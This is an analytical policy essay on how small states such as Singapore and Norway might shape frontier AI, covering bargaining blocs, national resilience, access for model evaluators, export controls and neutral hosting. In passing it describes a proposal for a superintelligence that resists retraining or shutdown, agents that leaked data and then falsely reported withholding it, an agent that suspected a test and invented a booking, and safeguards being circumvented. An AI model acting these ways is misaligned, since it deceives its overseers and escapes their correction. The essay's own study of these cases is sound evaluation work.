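The second stage is a safeguard in case the first fails. Middle powers would demand that American developers design superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Davidson argues that the United States would give up little, since it could still become rich and secure. But the AI would have to keep refusing even if a later American government tried to retrain it, replace it or switch it off. He concedes that this could mean permanently handing military and political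 power to an AI, and that checking the arrangement would be like predicting who would win a civil war.

Davidson suggests making this less drastic by limiting the commitment to about two years. That might cover the period when software improves fastest, after which the United States would again depend more on its allies' chip supplies. However, a reader of an earlier version of the essay pointed out that even a temporary handover might require as much trust as a permanent one, because the AI could make it permanent.

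Small states can make few credible threats. Finland shares a long border with Russia and relies on NATO, so nobody would believe a threat to switch to China. Singapore could make the threat more convincingly, but it would risk the trust it has built with both the United States and China. Finland and Singapore would depend on the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea to bargain for them, and the Dutch have already given in to American pressure over ASML. Any of these countries might also accept access for itself and leave the others out. A small state would therefore want a promise of equal access for every member before negotiations begin.

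Brookings opposes any use of supply chains as a threat, because it would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. One of Davidson's readers similarly worried that encouraging middle powers to play both sides would cause chaos during a period that will already be difficult.

### Stopping the race or joining it

A bloc could not carry out all these plans at once. A joint developer would have to buy huge numbers of American chips, and Washington would be unlikely to license them to governments that were threatening it with an embargo. The plans also rest on different views of using AI to speed up technical progress. Abecassis and colleagues expect frontier AI to speed up innovation in the other technologies it depends on, and count this as a reason to join in. Conjecture and ControlAI want to forbid AI from automating AI research because they expect such automation to give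 one country an unbeatable lead.

Davidson's plan is in effect a Vassal's Wager with better terms. He would help the United States stay ahead of China, whereas Conjecture and ControlAI want nobody to win. The two positions overlap somewhat, because he would have middle powers ask for a pause if the United States were on course for total dominance. But he considers a pause only a stopgap, because he thinks someone will eventually build superintelligence. One reader objected that this fatalism makes a ban less likely, and that middle powers would do better to fight for one.

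The right choice depends partly on how soon ASI might arrive, which no small state can know. If it is close and nobody can control it, a joint developer may add to the danger, and a treaty could come too late. Even the Conjecture and ControlAI researchers doubt that economic isolation would stop a superpower that believed it was about to win. If progress slows, a joint developer would still leave its members with data centres and trained staff, while an embargo would have lost them American trade and goodwill for little benefit. A joint developer is also easier to leave. Sweden could stop paying for a shared cluster after a few years, but repairing relations with Washington after joining an embargo would take much longer.

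## The case for putting national resilience first

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks that countries without a frontier developer cannot steer American or Chinese AI, and that they harm themselves by trying. In January 2026 he urged AI safety advocates in those countries to stop trying to influence foreign developers and instead help their own governments prepare for AI that will arrive regardless. He was writing for campaigners, researchers and funders, but a minister in Oslo or Singapore must also choose which of these goals to assign a few AI experts to.

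### Why Leicht expects outside pressure to fail

Advocates have tried passing laws that bind foreign developers, urging governments to lobby Washington, looking for supplies that a country could withhold, and gathering signatures for a treaty. Leicht objects to all of these because they use one country to put pressure on another country's laboratories. He also objects to laws that only set conditions for selling a model, because a developer won't build a separate model for Europe, so a European sales condition can govern how it trains the model for everyone.

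Such a law may hold while it places little burden on developers. Once the burden grows, Leicht expects them to ask the US government to intervene, and he doubts that European governments would then enforce the law. He thinks the EU's AI Act is heading this way. He has even less hope for the UN, which cannot impose anything that a major power opposes. He calls Conjecture and ControlAI honest about how much force their treaty plan would require, but he considers the need for that much force a reason to give up on the plan.

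Leicht also thinks that outside pressure worked better when few people cared about AI. His example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Rules like these start with mid-level officials, companies slowly build their compliance around them, and by the time politicians object, the rules are hard to remove. But governments now see AI as a matter of growth and security, and Washington watches for foreign rules that affect American companies. Leicht expects this to outlast the Trump administration, because Democrats would not be keen on European regulation of American AI either. AI's prominence might also lead American voters to demand limits themselves, but small states would have little to do with that.

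### What the attempts cost

In the United States, opponents of AI regulation can dismiss it as "European-style". Leicht argues that advocates made this worse by announcing that they would use foreign laws and treaties to constrain American companies. A treaty that might once have constrained those companies quietly now meets resistance from the start. His evidence is mostly his own impression of policy circles, and the Trump administration had other reasons to dislike international governance, so it is hard to tell how much harm the advocates did.

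The damage at home is easier to believe. Advocates ask a government to use scarce bargaining power for the benefit of the whole world. Many of them also hesitated to support new European data centres and models because they feared speeding up the AI race. A finance minister who wants growth has little reason to consult them about national AI strategy, even though they may understand the technology better than anyone else in the country.

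Some advocates reply that preventing human extinction is in every country's national interest. Leicht says that even if this is true, nobody has had much success in persuading people of it. A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose that Singapore could pay for a programme that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000. On average, this would save about 60 of Singapore's six million people and 80,000 people elsewhere. The programme might be good value for humanity, but a minister who answers to Singaporeans would compare those 60 lives with what the money could do in a hospital.

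Skilled people are also scarce. Leicht complains that mentoring programmes have steered people into American policy or global governance when they want to help their own countries. In *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers?*, a forum post on Leicht's essay, a Canadian describes having struggled to see any way to contribute except by winning a highly competitive job at an American organisation.

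### What resilience would involve

Leicht expects criminals and terrorists using AI to do some of their earliest and worst damage in middle powers, which have wealthy populations and less attentive governments. The US government can respond by regulating the models, but a country with no AI developer to regulate has to pay for defences. Leicht favours technologies that help defenders before they help attackers, and suggests funding them as part of Europe's rearmament. In *Cut Off*, Leicht also recommends screening the manufacture of proteins that could be used in biological weapons, and securing data centres against theft.

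These defences can make other countries safer too. If a Finnish team finds a flaw in widely used software, everyone can install the fix. Developers and the US government would also have less reason to withhold powerful models if the world were harder to attack. Resilience largely avoids the free-rider problem that weakens the case for specialising, because a Danish hospital that survives a cyberattack benefits Danes even if no other country copies its defences.

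Leicht's second concern is economic disempowerment, in which AI moves income and power from a country's workers to foreign AI companies. The United States could tax those companies and compensate its workers, but Denmark would have far less to tax. If the Danish economy grew three percentage points a year more slowly than the American one, its size relative to the American economy would halve in roughly 24 years. With a gap of ten points, that would take a little over seven years. In an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Leicht guessed that a treasury might lose half or more of its tax on any income that moved from wages to AI systems. He would raise corporate income tax to make up for this, and would avoid taxing AI use because that would make local companies less competitive.

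Leicht would also make it easier for workers to change jobs. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, he praises Denmark's "flexicurity", which lets companies dismiss people quickly but gives dismissed workers generous temporary benefits and retraining.

Leicht and the policy writer Dean Ball set out the questions for a national strategy in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026). A government has to secure access to imported AI, reform its public services to use it, find a part of the AI economy that others will pay for, and support people who lose income. Leicht considers this safety work because countries that fail at it could make the world less stable. A government might use a temporary lead in AI to attack a neighbour, or a desperate chip supplier might try to halt AI development. He would support such strategies even if they made governments less interested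 in regulating frontier models.

### Whether the argument fits small states

Leicht's *What AI Summits Are For* defines AI middle powers as countries that don't develop frontier AI but can still matter far beyond their borders. Singapore and Sweden might qualify. Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026) lists Norway and Switzerland among the "usual tag-alongs" of the Western alliance.

His argument about pressure is stronger for small states. If the EU can't make American developers obey a costly rule, Norway certainly can't. Small states also have fewer experts, so each one who works on a treaty leaves a larger gap at home.

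The argument that such efforts waste leverage over the United States and cause resentment there is weaker. Singapore has little such leverage to waste, and Washington has much less reason to resent a free testing toolkit than a European law. Norway and Finland's Call for Control is closer to the public campaigning that Leicht warns against.

His alternative suits some small states better than others. Denmark already has the labour market he wants, but he lists Singapore among the economies most exposed to AI because it relies heavily on services. Defence also has fixed costs, since a team that watches for AI-enabled attacks needs many of the same specialists whether it protects six million people or sixty million. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that earlier cyber crises showed that middle powers are stronger together, which applies even more to small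 states. A country that puts resilience first may therefore still need to work with its neighbours.

### Aligning with one power or keeping a choice

A country that wants to defend itself with AI needs a source of models. An old model may be good enough for translating documents, but Leicht points out that in cyber defence, how capable a defender's model needs to be depends on the attacker's model. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that the chance of needing frontier models is high enough that no responsible middle power should go without them.

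A small state can gain security and access to AI by committing to American or Chinese technology, which Chatham House calls "alignment". The country may then have to adopt its patron's standards, go without the rival's technology, and accept whatever happens when its patron's priorities change. Chatham House therefore recommends "informed dependence", in which the country gets the terms in writing, including when either side may suspend them. It also keeps enough experts that it can evaluate foreign AI and leave the arrangement if the terms get worse.

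Chatham House's example is the United Arab Emirates, which used its money, energy and location to win access to advanced models and a large American-backed data centre project. Leicht is more sceptical, and told 80,000 Hours that the UAE had struggled to get permission to import the chips at all. Few small states could offer as much as the UAE did.

Leicht also wants countries to move closer to American AI, but he would rely less on Washington's promises. He prefers contracts with developers, because the US government can reopen a deal over an unrelated dispute. He says Washington brought food safety standards into talks on a technology agreement with Britain. A developer that depended on a Norwegian data centre would have a reason to lobby Washington on Norway's behalf. Alignment, as Chatham House describes it, spares a country the cost of building a specialised industry, but Leicht thinks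 a country needs one to remain worth trading with.

The US export order of June 2026 is awkward for both plans. Lawfare describes it as the first US export control on an AI model. Leicht argued in the interview that it did not break the principle of equal access, since Americans lost the model too. But they lost it only because Anthropic could not check nationality. Otherwise the order would have cut off only foreign customers, which Leicht's contracts are meant to prevent. In *The Moonshot*, written the same month, he concluded that no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI. He still preferred managed dependence in most scenarios because the alternative, a joint frontier developer, would cost about $500 billion over four years.

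Even after the US government lifted the controls, it still ran what Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) called essentially a licensing regime for frontier models. This strengthens the argument for keeping alternatives.

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty" to preserve a choice between the United States and China. A group of countries would keep buying American products and using cheap Chinese open models, but would build their own capacity where losing access would do the most harm, such as in hospitals, power grids and telecommunications. Governments would commit part of their purchasing to suppliers within the group. EU public authorities alone spend about €2 trillion a year, compared with the €10 billion in public money available for the EU's AI gigafactories.

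Leicht fears that preferring local suppliers would leave companies with worse AI, make them less competitive and create demands for more protection. The Brookings plan limits this danger by concentrating on critical services, where security matters more than price. Small states could not support such suppliers with their own purchases, so the Nordic countries would have to join a larger group. Brookings mentions them only as possible later members. They could adopt the cheaper parts of the plan sooner, such as keeping an open model ready in case they lose access to a closed one.

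### Replies to Leicht

Leicht's case is about pressure, but much of what small states do involves none. Singapore can publish a better way to test a model without threatening anyone, and a developer can adopt it because it works. The troubles of European regulation are weak evidence about whether this will succeed. Leicht could still object that the testers would be more useful working on domestic problems. However, he told 80,000 Hours that developers should not let AI improve itself in a closed loop while evaluation and oversight are as weak as they are now. If he is right, better evaluation is valuable, and he gives no reason why a small state couldn't help provide it.

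Resilience also depends on knowing what frontier models can do. According to ORF Middle East, Singapore's monetary authority called in the heads of major banks to discuss the cyber risks from Mythos. On 5 May 2026, Tan Kiat How told parliament that the government had no direct access to the model and did not assume that it would always get early access to others. Singapore was preparing its banks for a model it could not test directly. Leicht predicts that American security agencies will increasingly see new models first, followed by trusted American companies and perhaps a few foreign ones. If he is right, a small state needs testers with good connections abroad to know which attacks to prepare for.

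Oladimeji, writing from Nigeria in reply to Leicht, argues that national interest and global safety are inseparable, because a Nigerian official who understands how AI fails can protect Nigerians better and contribute more to international negotiations. This is a good argument for training people, but governments still have to choose what those people work on. Testing whether a model can break into a Norwegian power company helps Norway directly. A government that put resilience first would probably fund tests of whether an unreleased model hides its intentions from its developer last, because they mostly help everyone else.

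Loss of control is the hardest problem for Leicht's argument. Good computer security would help against an escaped model no more capable than the ones that hacked Hugging Face, but Denmark's defences would matter very little against an AI that could outthink all its opponents. When 80,000 Hours asked him about this, Leicht said that losing control of AI depends partly on people making stupid decisions. He expects fewer of these in a stable world where several countries have a say and can withdraw computing power or supplies. He admitted he could not trace the effect step by step.

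That answer relies on the kind of leverage that Leicht tells safety advocates to stop seeking. He thinks countries might regain influence over AI development if they first become strong by pursuing their own interests, but this could take many years and would help Denmark much less than Germany. Still, if Denmark can't defend against a danger at home, it may not be able to reduce it abroad either. Someone who considers loss of control the main risk has good reason to think resilience isn't enough, but still has to show that Danish work on testing or treaties would reduce that risk.

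### Evidence that would count for or against him

Leicht would be wrong about outside pressure if a developer delayed or changed a model because of a foreign law and kept to that decision when it became expensive. It would also count against him if the United States and China adopted limits they had rejected until small states pressed for them. An agreement the two powers reached for their own reasons would not count against him, because he denies only that outsiders can force one on them. If they used a testing method from Singapore to carry out the agreement, that would support the case for specialising without showing that Singapore had any leverage.

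His case would be stronger if governments stopped enforcing their AI laws under American pressure, or if proposals lost support in Washington because foreign governments had backed them. His alternative needs separate evidence. If it is right, countries with access contracts should keep access the next time the United States restricts a model, while others lose it. Countries that invested early in defence should suffer less from AI-enabled attacks than similar countries that did not. If an AI escaped its developer's control and did as much damage in well-defended countries as elsewhere, local resilience would look like a poor first priority.

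## Can a state test models it does not own?

A small state can test any AI product on the market, and Singapore has done so carefully. Finding out what an unreleased American model could do for a criminal is much harder, because the developer has to supply a special version and the US government has to tolerate this. Britain usually gets such versions, but no one has announced that Singapore does. Lack of access weakens the case for specialising, since a country that can test only finished products will usually find problems after the developer has released the model.

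### Levels of evaluator access

An evaluator's access can range from using the public product to having the model's weights. Most public products have safeguards, meaning training and filters that make the model refuse dangerous requests.

| What the tester gets | What it can show | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The public product, through a chat window or an API (a connection for other software) | How the model behaves for ordinary customers | Whether a refusal comes from a lack of skill or from the safeguards |
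| A version without safeguards | What the model can do for someone who defeats the safeguards | How well the safeguards work |
| Internal records, such as training logs and incident reports | How the developer trained, tested and used the model | Whatever the developer did not record or chose not to show |
| The weights | How the model works inside, and which abilities further training brings out | How the developer trained it, and what its other software adds |

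Testers need deeper access to show that a model is safe than to show that it is dangerous. If the public version of a model breaks into a test network, the tester knows it has that ability. A refusal is less conclusive, because a criminal who finds a way around the safeguards might still succeed.

The timing of a test matters as much as its depth. If a tester finds a serious flaw before release, the developer can still fix it or delay the release. After release, the same finding mostly helps customers and defenders protect themselves.

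Some developers publish their models' weights, and any state with enough computing power can test those models, including their internal workings, without asking permission. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten. A Finnish team could learn a lot from open models about attacks that criminals will soon be able to run. But the institute warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in closed ones. A team that relied on open models might not learn of the next jump until after it had happened.

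### A $168 test that needs permission

In November 2026 the British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model can attack without harming anyone. The range, called Zero Energy, imitates a well-defended company and has no deliberate weak spot. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model broke in on all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage. At that price, 12 runs would cost about $2,000, which any government could afford.

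Money would not have been enough, though. The institute tested a pre-release version, and the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that its testers had disabled the cyber safeguards. The results therefore don't show what an ordinary customer could do. If Finland had paid for the same 12 runs through a public account, the model might well have refused to attack, and Finland would have learned more about OpenAI's safeguards than about the model's hacking ability.

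The usage bill also leaves out most of the work. The institute and SpecterOps, a security company, spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt, but both of the newer models Constantin describes succeeded the first time the institute tried them. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer. The range can no longer show how much better the next model is, so the testers need a harder test. A small institute would struggle to keep replacing tests at that rate.

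OpenAI also gained from the arrangement, because the results supported its decision to rate the model "Critical" for cyber capability. A developer has a reason to give access to outsiders who can build a test that it can't easily build itself. Building such a test is probably a small state's best route to deeper access, but the state needs a speciality that the developer wants and that can't be used without that access.

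### Singapore's institute

Singapore's government chose an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) as its AI safety institute. NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024) dates the decision to 22 May 2024. The centre shares the technical work with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that also develops policy and works with institutes abroad.

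According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, a grant of S$50 million (about US$39 million) has funded the centre since October 2022. Besides testing models, the centre has to use this money to support university research, help companies develop products, run a testing ground for data sharing and train 100 researchers. Its published tests come from small teams. Eight people signed the report on its 2026 evaluation with South Korea, four of them from the Korean institute.

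The Singaporean institute focuses on two kinds of testing. One checks whether models work safely in different languages and cultures, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Malay or Tamil. The other examines AI agents, models that use tools such as email and databases to carry out multi-step tasks. Developers sell both models and agents in Singapore, so the institute can do much of this work with ordinary customer access.

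#### The test of data leaks with South Korea

Most research on how agents leak data deals with attackers who trick them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) covers routine office work in which nobody is trying to steal anything. Each institute wrote six scenarios. In one from Singapore, an agent has to send another company a meeting summary that leaves out a note about possibly suing that company. In one from Korea, an agent has to pass a customer's request to two suppliers, each of which may see different details.

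The institutes tested three large models through APIs. Each institute built its own test environments and ran all 12 scenarios ten times with each model, for 720 runs in total. A fourth model simulated the human user and marked the results. For each task, the researchers wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, some on whether the agent did the job and some on whether it protected the data. Marking was based on the full record of the agent's actions, so it could catch a leak that the agent's final answer didn't mention.

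The agents met most of the individual criteria, but they often made a mistake somewhere in a task. Depending on the model and the set of scenarios, 17% to 58% of Singapore's runs and 15% to 35% of South Korea's were fully correct and fully safe. This can easily happen even when scores on single criteria are high, because an agent with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria has only a 35% chance of meeting them all.

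Agents sometimes completed a task but broke data rules in the process. In one scenario, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must keep secret. Two of the models completed the task in full in all ten of Singapore's runs but broke at least one data rule every time, while the third model broke none. In another scenario, an agent wrote in its reasoning that it must not tell a customer about an internal risk flag. It then included the flag in its message to the customer and recorded that the flag had been withheld.

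These findings could help a bank decide what to let an agent do, but not which product to choose, because the institutes did not name the models. This weakens the argument that local buyers can act on a small state's test results.

The two institutes also got different scores from the same scenarios. On the six written in Singapore, the best model produced 35 perfect runs out of 60 in Singapore's environment and 21 out of 60 in South Korea's. Baek and colleagues designed the evaluation partly to test whether the environment affects the results, and it did. A regulator that set a pass mark for such a test would also have to specify the software used to run it.

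Some of the difference may come from the marking. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) found that human reviewers disagreed with the marking model on 18% of its safety judgements in the institutes' earlier round, which used 11 scenarios and a different set of models. Singapore published its tasks and testing software, so other countries can look for the causes themselves.

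In rare cases, all in one scenario, agents recognised that they were being tested. When a flight-booking site failed to open, one agent concluded that it was in a demonstration, invented a reservation and added it to the calendar. This is a problem for every evaluator, because an agent that suspects a test may behave differently with a real customer.

#### Joint exercises and red-teaming

The institute also takes part in tests run by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI safety institutes and similar government bodies. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes the network's third exercise, in which nine members tested AI agents: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and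 Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The members mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, so they treated the scores as secondary.

The exercise gave Singapore influence over how other governments test agents, including much larger ones such as Japan and France, but no closer access to the models. It is much easier to share a testing method than to share access to a model, because developers usually grant access to a particular tester.

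In 2026 the institute also held a red-teaming challenge, in which participants deliberately try to make AI systems fail. A summary accompanying the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists two of the lessons: AI applications behaved inconsistently on security, and their protections were inadequate in some languages. The language finding is useful because developers in San Francisco may have few testers who speak South-East Asian languages. Again, the institute could discover this by testing finished applications.

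### Whether Singapore sees models before release

On 14 October 2026, Anthropic signed a memorandum with Singapore's digital ministry and promised technical exchanges on evaluating its models. Michael Sellitto, the company's head of policy for Asia-Pacific, said that Singapore did not receive priority access to unreleased models and that any organisation could apply to the company's verification programme for cybersecurity work (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). Singapore was therefore in much the same position as in May, when it had no direct access to Mythos.

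Singapore's other agreements don't clearly promise more. In June, IMDA and Microsoft agreed to explore ways to get access to frontier models for safety tests. Malay Mail (2026) reports that they would also develop a policy framework for "trusted access". *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) notes that Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its cloud service, but IMDA acknowledges that Microsoft is not a leading frontier developer itself. Microsoft probably cannot give Singapore another company's model with the safeguards removed.

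Singapore's May agreements with OpenAI and Google are mainly about using AI. According to TechNode Global, the OpenAI agreement includes commitments of more than S$300 million for applied AI, training and wider access to AI tools. The Google agreement includes some safety work. According to Digital Watch's *Singapore and Google expand partnership on frontier AI deployment*, Google and Singaporean agencies are testing how AI agents operate computers and will develop safety tests in several languages.

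American testers get much more access. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports an announcement by the US Commerce Department's testing centre that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting it review models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the centre has done more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models. These agreements are voluntary, but the developers know that the same government can restrict their exports.

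Britain is the more useful comparison because it has no such power over American companies, yet its AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. A foreign government can therefore get deep access to models it does not own. But Britain is a middle power that set up its institute early and hired many people from AI companies, so its success is only modest evidence that Singapore or Norway could do the same.

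A memorandum is also easy to abandon. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes its agreements with AI companies as high-level and not legally binding. If Singapore's agreements are similar, a developer could skip a test before an important launch without breaking a contract.

### Private evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave some private evaluators access that governments rarely get. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI.

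Anthropic's arrangement seems to allow deeper investigation, because someone with an employee's access can follow up a suspicion without first negotiating a new project. OpenAI's arrangement brings in more organisations with different skills, so a mistake by one is less likely to go unnoticed. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, while its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI can remove confidential information from reports and ask for publication to be delayed.

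METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) relied on internal data that tests of a public product could not have provided. From this data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. Officials in a small state can therefore read the conclusion but have to trust METR on much of the reasoning.

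Small states might try to place their own experts in such teams, or help to fund the evaluators. Funding would cost much less than building another national institute, but it would not give a government the right to see what a developer has redacted. An evaluator that works inside a company by invitation may also hesitate to anger that company. A small state with some experts of its own could at least judge whether the evaluator had asked the right questions.

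### The export order of June 2026

Even ordinary access depends on the US government. On 2 June 2026, the Trump administration issued an executive order that created a voluntary process for working with developers on the release of frontier models. A company then told officials that it had found a way around the safeguards on another company's model, Anthropic's Mythos. Axios reports that the administration tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to hold back its latest models.

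The Commerce Department then issued an order on 12 June requiring a licence for any foreigner's access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic switched both models off and called the order a misunderstanding. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked until the government strengthened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks.

The legal basis was new. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department relied on two powers. The first lets it set temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when foreign military intelligence might get hold of a product. The rules tie this second power to particular countries, including China and Russia, but here the department applied it to all foreigners.

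It also treated remote use of a model as an export. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, the same department had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. The remote-access bill that the House had passed in January was still before Congress, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department did not yet have this authority. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

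The government began to ease its controls on 26 June, when a second letter let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. The letter also allowed access for foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not cover Fable 5. The Business Times' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also limiting its new model's release while it worked with Washington on rules for future launches. Fable 5's shutdown ended after the government relaxed the controls on 30 June.

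For a foreign tester, the order's scope is more worrying than the length of the shutdown. The order covered use through an API, the lowest level of access and the one Singapore and South Korea had relied on for their test of data leaks. It also covered foreign governments, so a national safety institute needed a licence like anyone else. Mayer Brown suggests that the department may only have wanted to control these models' hacking abilities. If so, evaluations of how agents handle office data are at less risk than evaluations of cyberattacks, which governments arguably need more.

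Washington's order cutting off foreign users was also a response to someone finding a weakness in a model's safeguards, which is what evaluators try to do. A small state's institute that found a similar weakness would have to consider whether its own country might lose access to the model if it reported the problem.

### The interruption of Britain's access

Britain had a similar experience three months later, in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute before an American review. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) gives the official aim as making sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter explanation from the White House, "Because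 they're American companies".

Anthropic's cooperation may already have been weakening. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the company had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month.

The administration soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a British newspaper report of 11 October that developers could again share models with the institute before release. By 10 November, British testers were running the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. The episode did little lasting damage and suggests Washington sees some value in foreign testing, or at least little reason to upset an ally over it. The British institute has more expertise than almost any other foreign tester, but that alone did not guarantee its access.

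### Borrowing access from Britain

A small state that can't get early access could try to learn from a country that can. In the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), signed on 12 November 2026, British and Norwegian ministers commit to explore closer cooperation between the British institute and its Norwegian partner, AI Norway. The two would share good practice on testing and security, as well as knowledge of advanced AI's capabilities and risks.

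If British testers explained how they built Zero Energy, AI Norway could build a similar range for a Norwegian power company with much less work. An early warning about a new model's abilities would also give Norwegian companies time to fix their software, even if nobody at AI Norway had used the model.

The statement doesn't mention access to models, however, and it creates no legal rights or obligations. It allows for other "practical cooperation", which might include joint tests. The Call for Control demands access more openly, but a British minister can't promise Norway access to OpenAI's models. Britain's own agreements with developers may also limit what its testers can share.

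Singapore's experience suggests that Norway should keep its expectations low. GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts* describes a 2024 agreement under which the British and Singaporean institutes would share knowledge and work on testing. The agreement may well have improved Singapore's methods, but two years later Singapore still had no priority access to Anthropic's unreleased models. A state that relies on another country's access also loses it whenever that country does. If Washington had kept its September request in force, Norway would have signed its statement with an institute that had no new American models to learn from.

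### What would settle the question

The clearest proof would be a report by Singapore, Norway or another small state on tests it ran on a model without safeguards before the developer released it. A developer might grant this access once as a favour, but several such reports in a row, covering models from more than one developer, would show that small states can get it regularly. The evidence would be stronger still if a developer delayed a release or changed a model because of what the testers found.

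Singapore's agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic should soon provide some evidence. If they produce only meetings and tests of public products over the next few major releases, Singapore's reputation for testing is not enough to get its testers access to models before release. Norway's statement with Britain can be judged in a similar way, by whether staff from AI Norway work on a British test of an unreleased model or only read about it afterwards.

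The next American restriction will show whether such access lasts. If the US government exempts foreign safety institutes, small states can rely on it. If the institutes are shut out again, small states will need to keep enough skill and computing power to test open models on their own machines.

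## Do rival powers agree to more when a neutral state hosts them?

A state whose testers cannot get early access to American models can still host talks between Americans and Chinese. A neutral host is a state that rivals accept as a meeting place, or as the seat of an institution, because it is not part of their rivalry. Singapore and Switzerland both want this role in AI. A host can bring together people who would not otherwise meet, choose what they discuss, help draft what they agree on, and house a permanent institution. So far, this has worked better with experts than with governments. When the American and Chinese governments sought an agreement on AI in 2026, they met in their own cities.

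### Singapore's list of research priorities

On 26 April 2025, Singapore gathered more than 100 people from 11 countries for a conference on AI safety. Some worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, and others for Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The US and Chinese governments had not held official talks on AI for almost a year, and would not resume them until well over a year later. The conference therefore kept some leading researchers from both countries in contact during that gap.

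The conference produced the first Singapore Consensus on research priorities. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) describe how they wrote it in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A committee of eight, with members from American, Chinese, Canadian and Singaporean institutions, drafted it from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 33 governments, and from priorities that developers and government institutes had already published. All the participants received the draft, and the committee revised it over several rounds of comments. Two officials from Singapore's IMDA helped coordinate the writing.

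The list has three parts:

- **Risk assessment** covers ways to measure how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes secure facilities where outside auditors could test a model without being able to steal it.
- **Development** covers how to specify what a system should do, build it to that specification and check that it complies.
- **Control** covers how to monitor a system in use and intervene when it misbehaves. The 2025 edition also put society's ability to withstand AI failures here.

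Singapore made agreement easier by leaving out policy questions, such as whether to slow AI development and who should enforce a limit. Contributors also spoke for themselves rather than for their employers or governments, so a Chinese professor and an OpenAI researcher could endorse the same list without committing anyone to act on it. Song and colleagues looked for "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors gain from sharing. They compared this to Boeing and Airbus exchanging safety information while competing for customers.

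The timing helped Singapore's reputation as a host. In February 2025, the United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. An interviewee told Euronews (2025) that Singapore had been "clever" to show there was an agreement after all. But the two texts are hard to compare, because France asked governments to sign a political statement, while Singapore asked experts what to study.

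#### The 2026 edition

Singapore held a second conference in May 2026 and published a new edition in July, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Ant Group and the large American developers. In 2025 the Chinese participants had come mainly from universities and research laboratories. Huawei has been on a US trade blacklist since 2019, so its staff might well have found it harder to take part in a similar meeting in San Francisco. This is probably the clearest example of a host bringing together people who would otherwise have struggled to meet.

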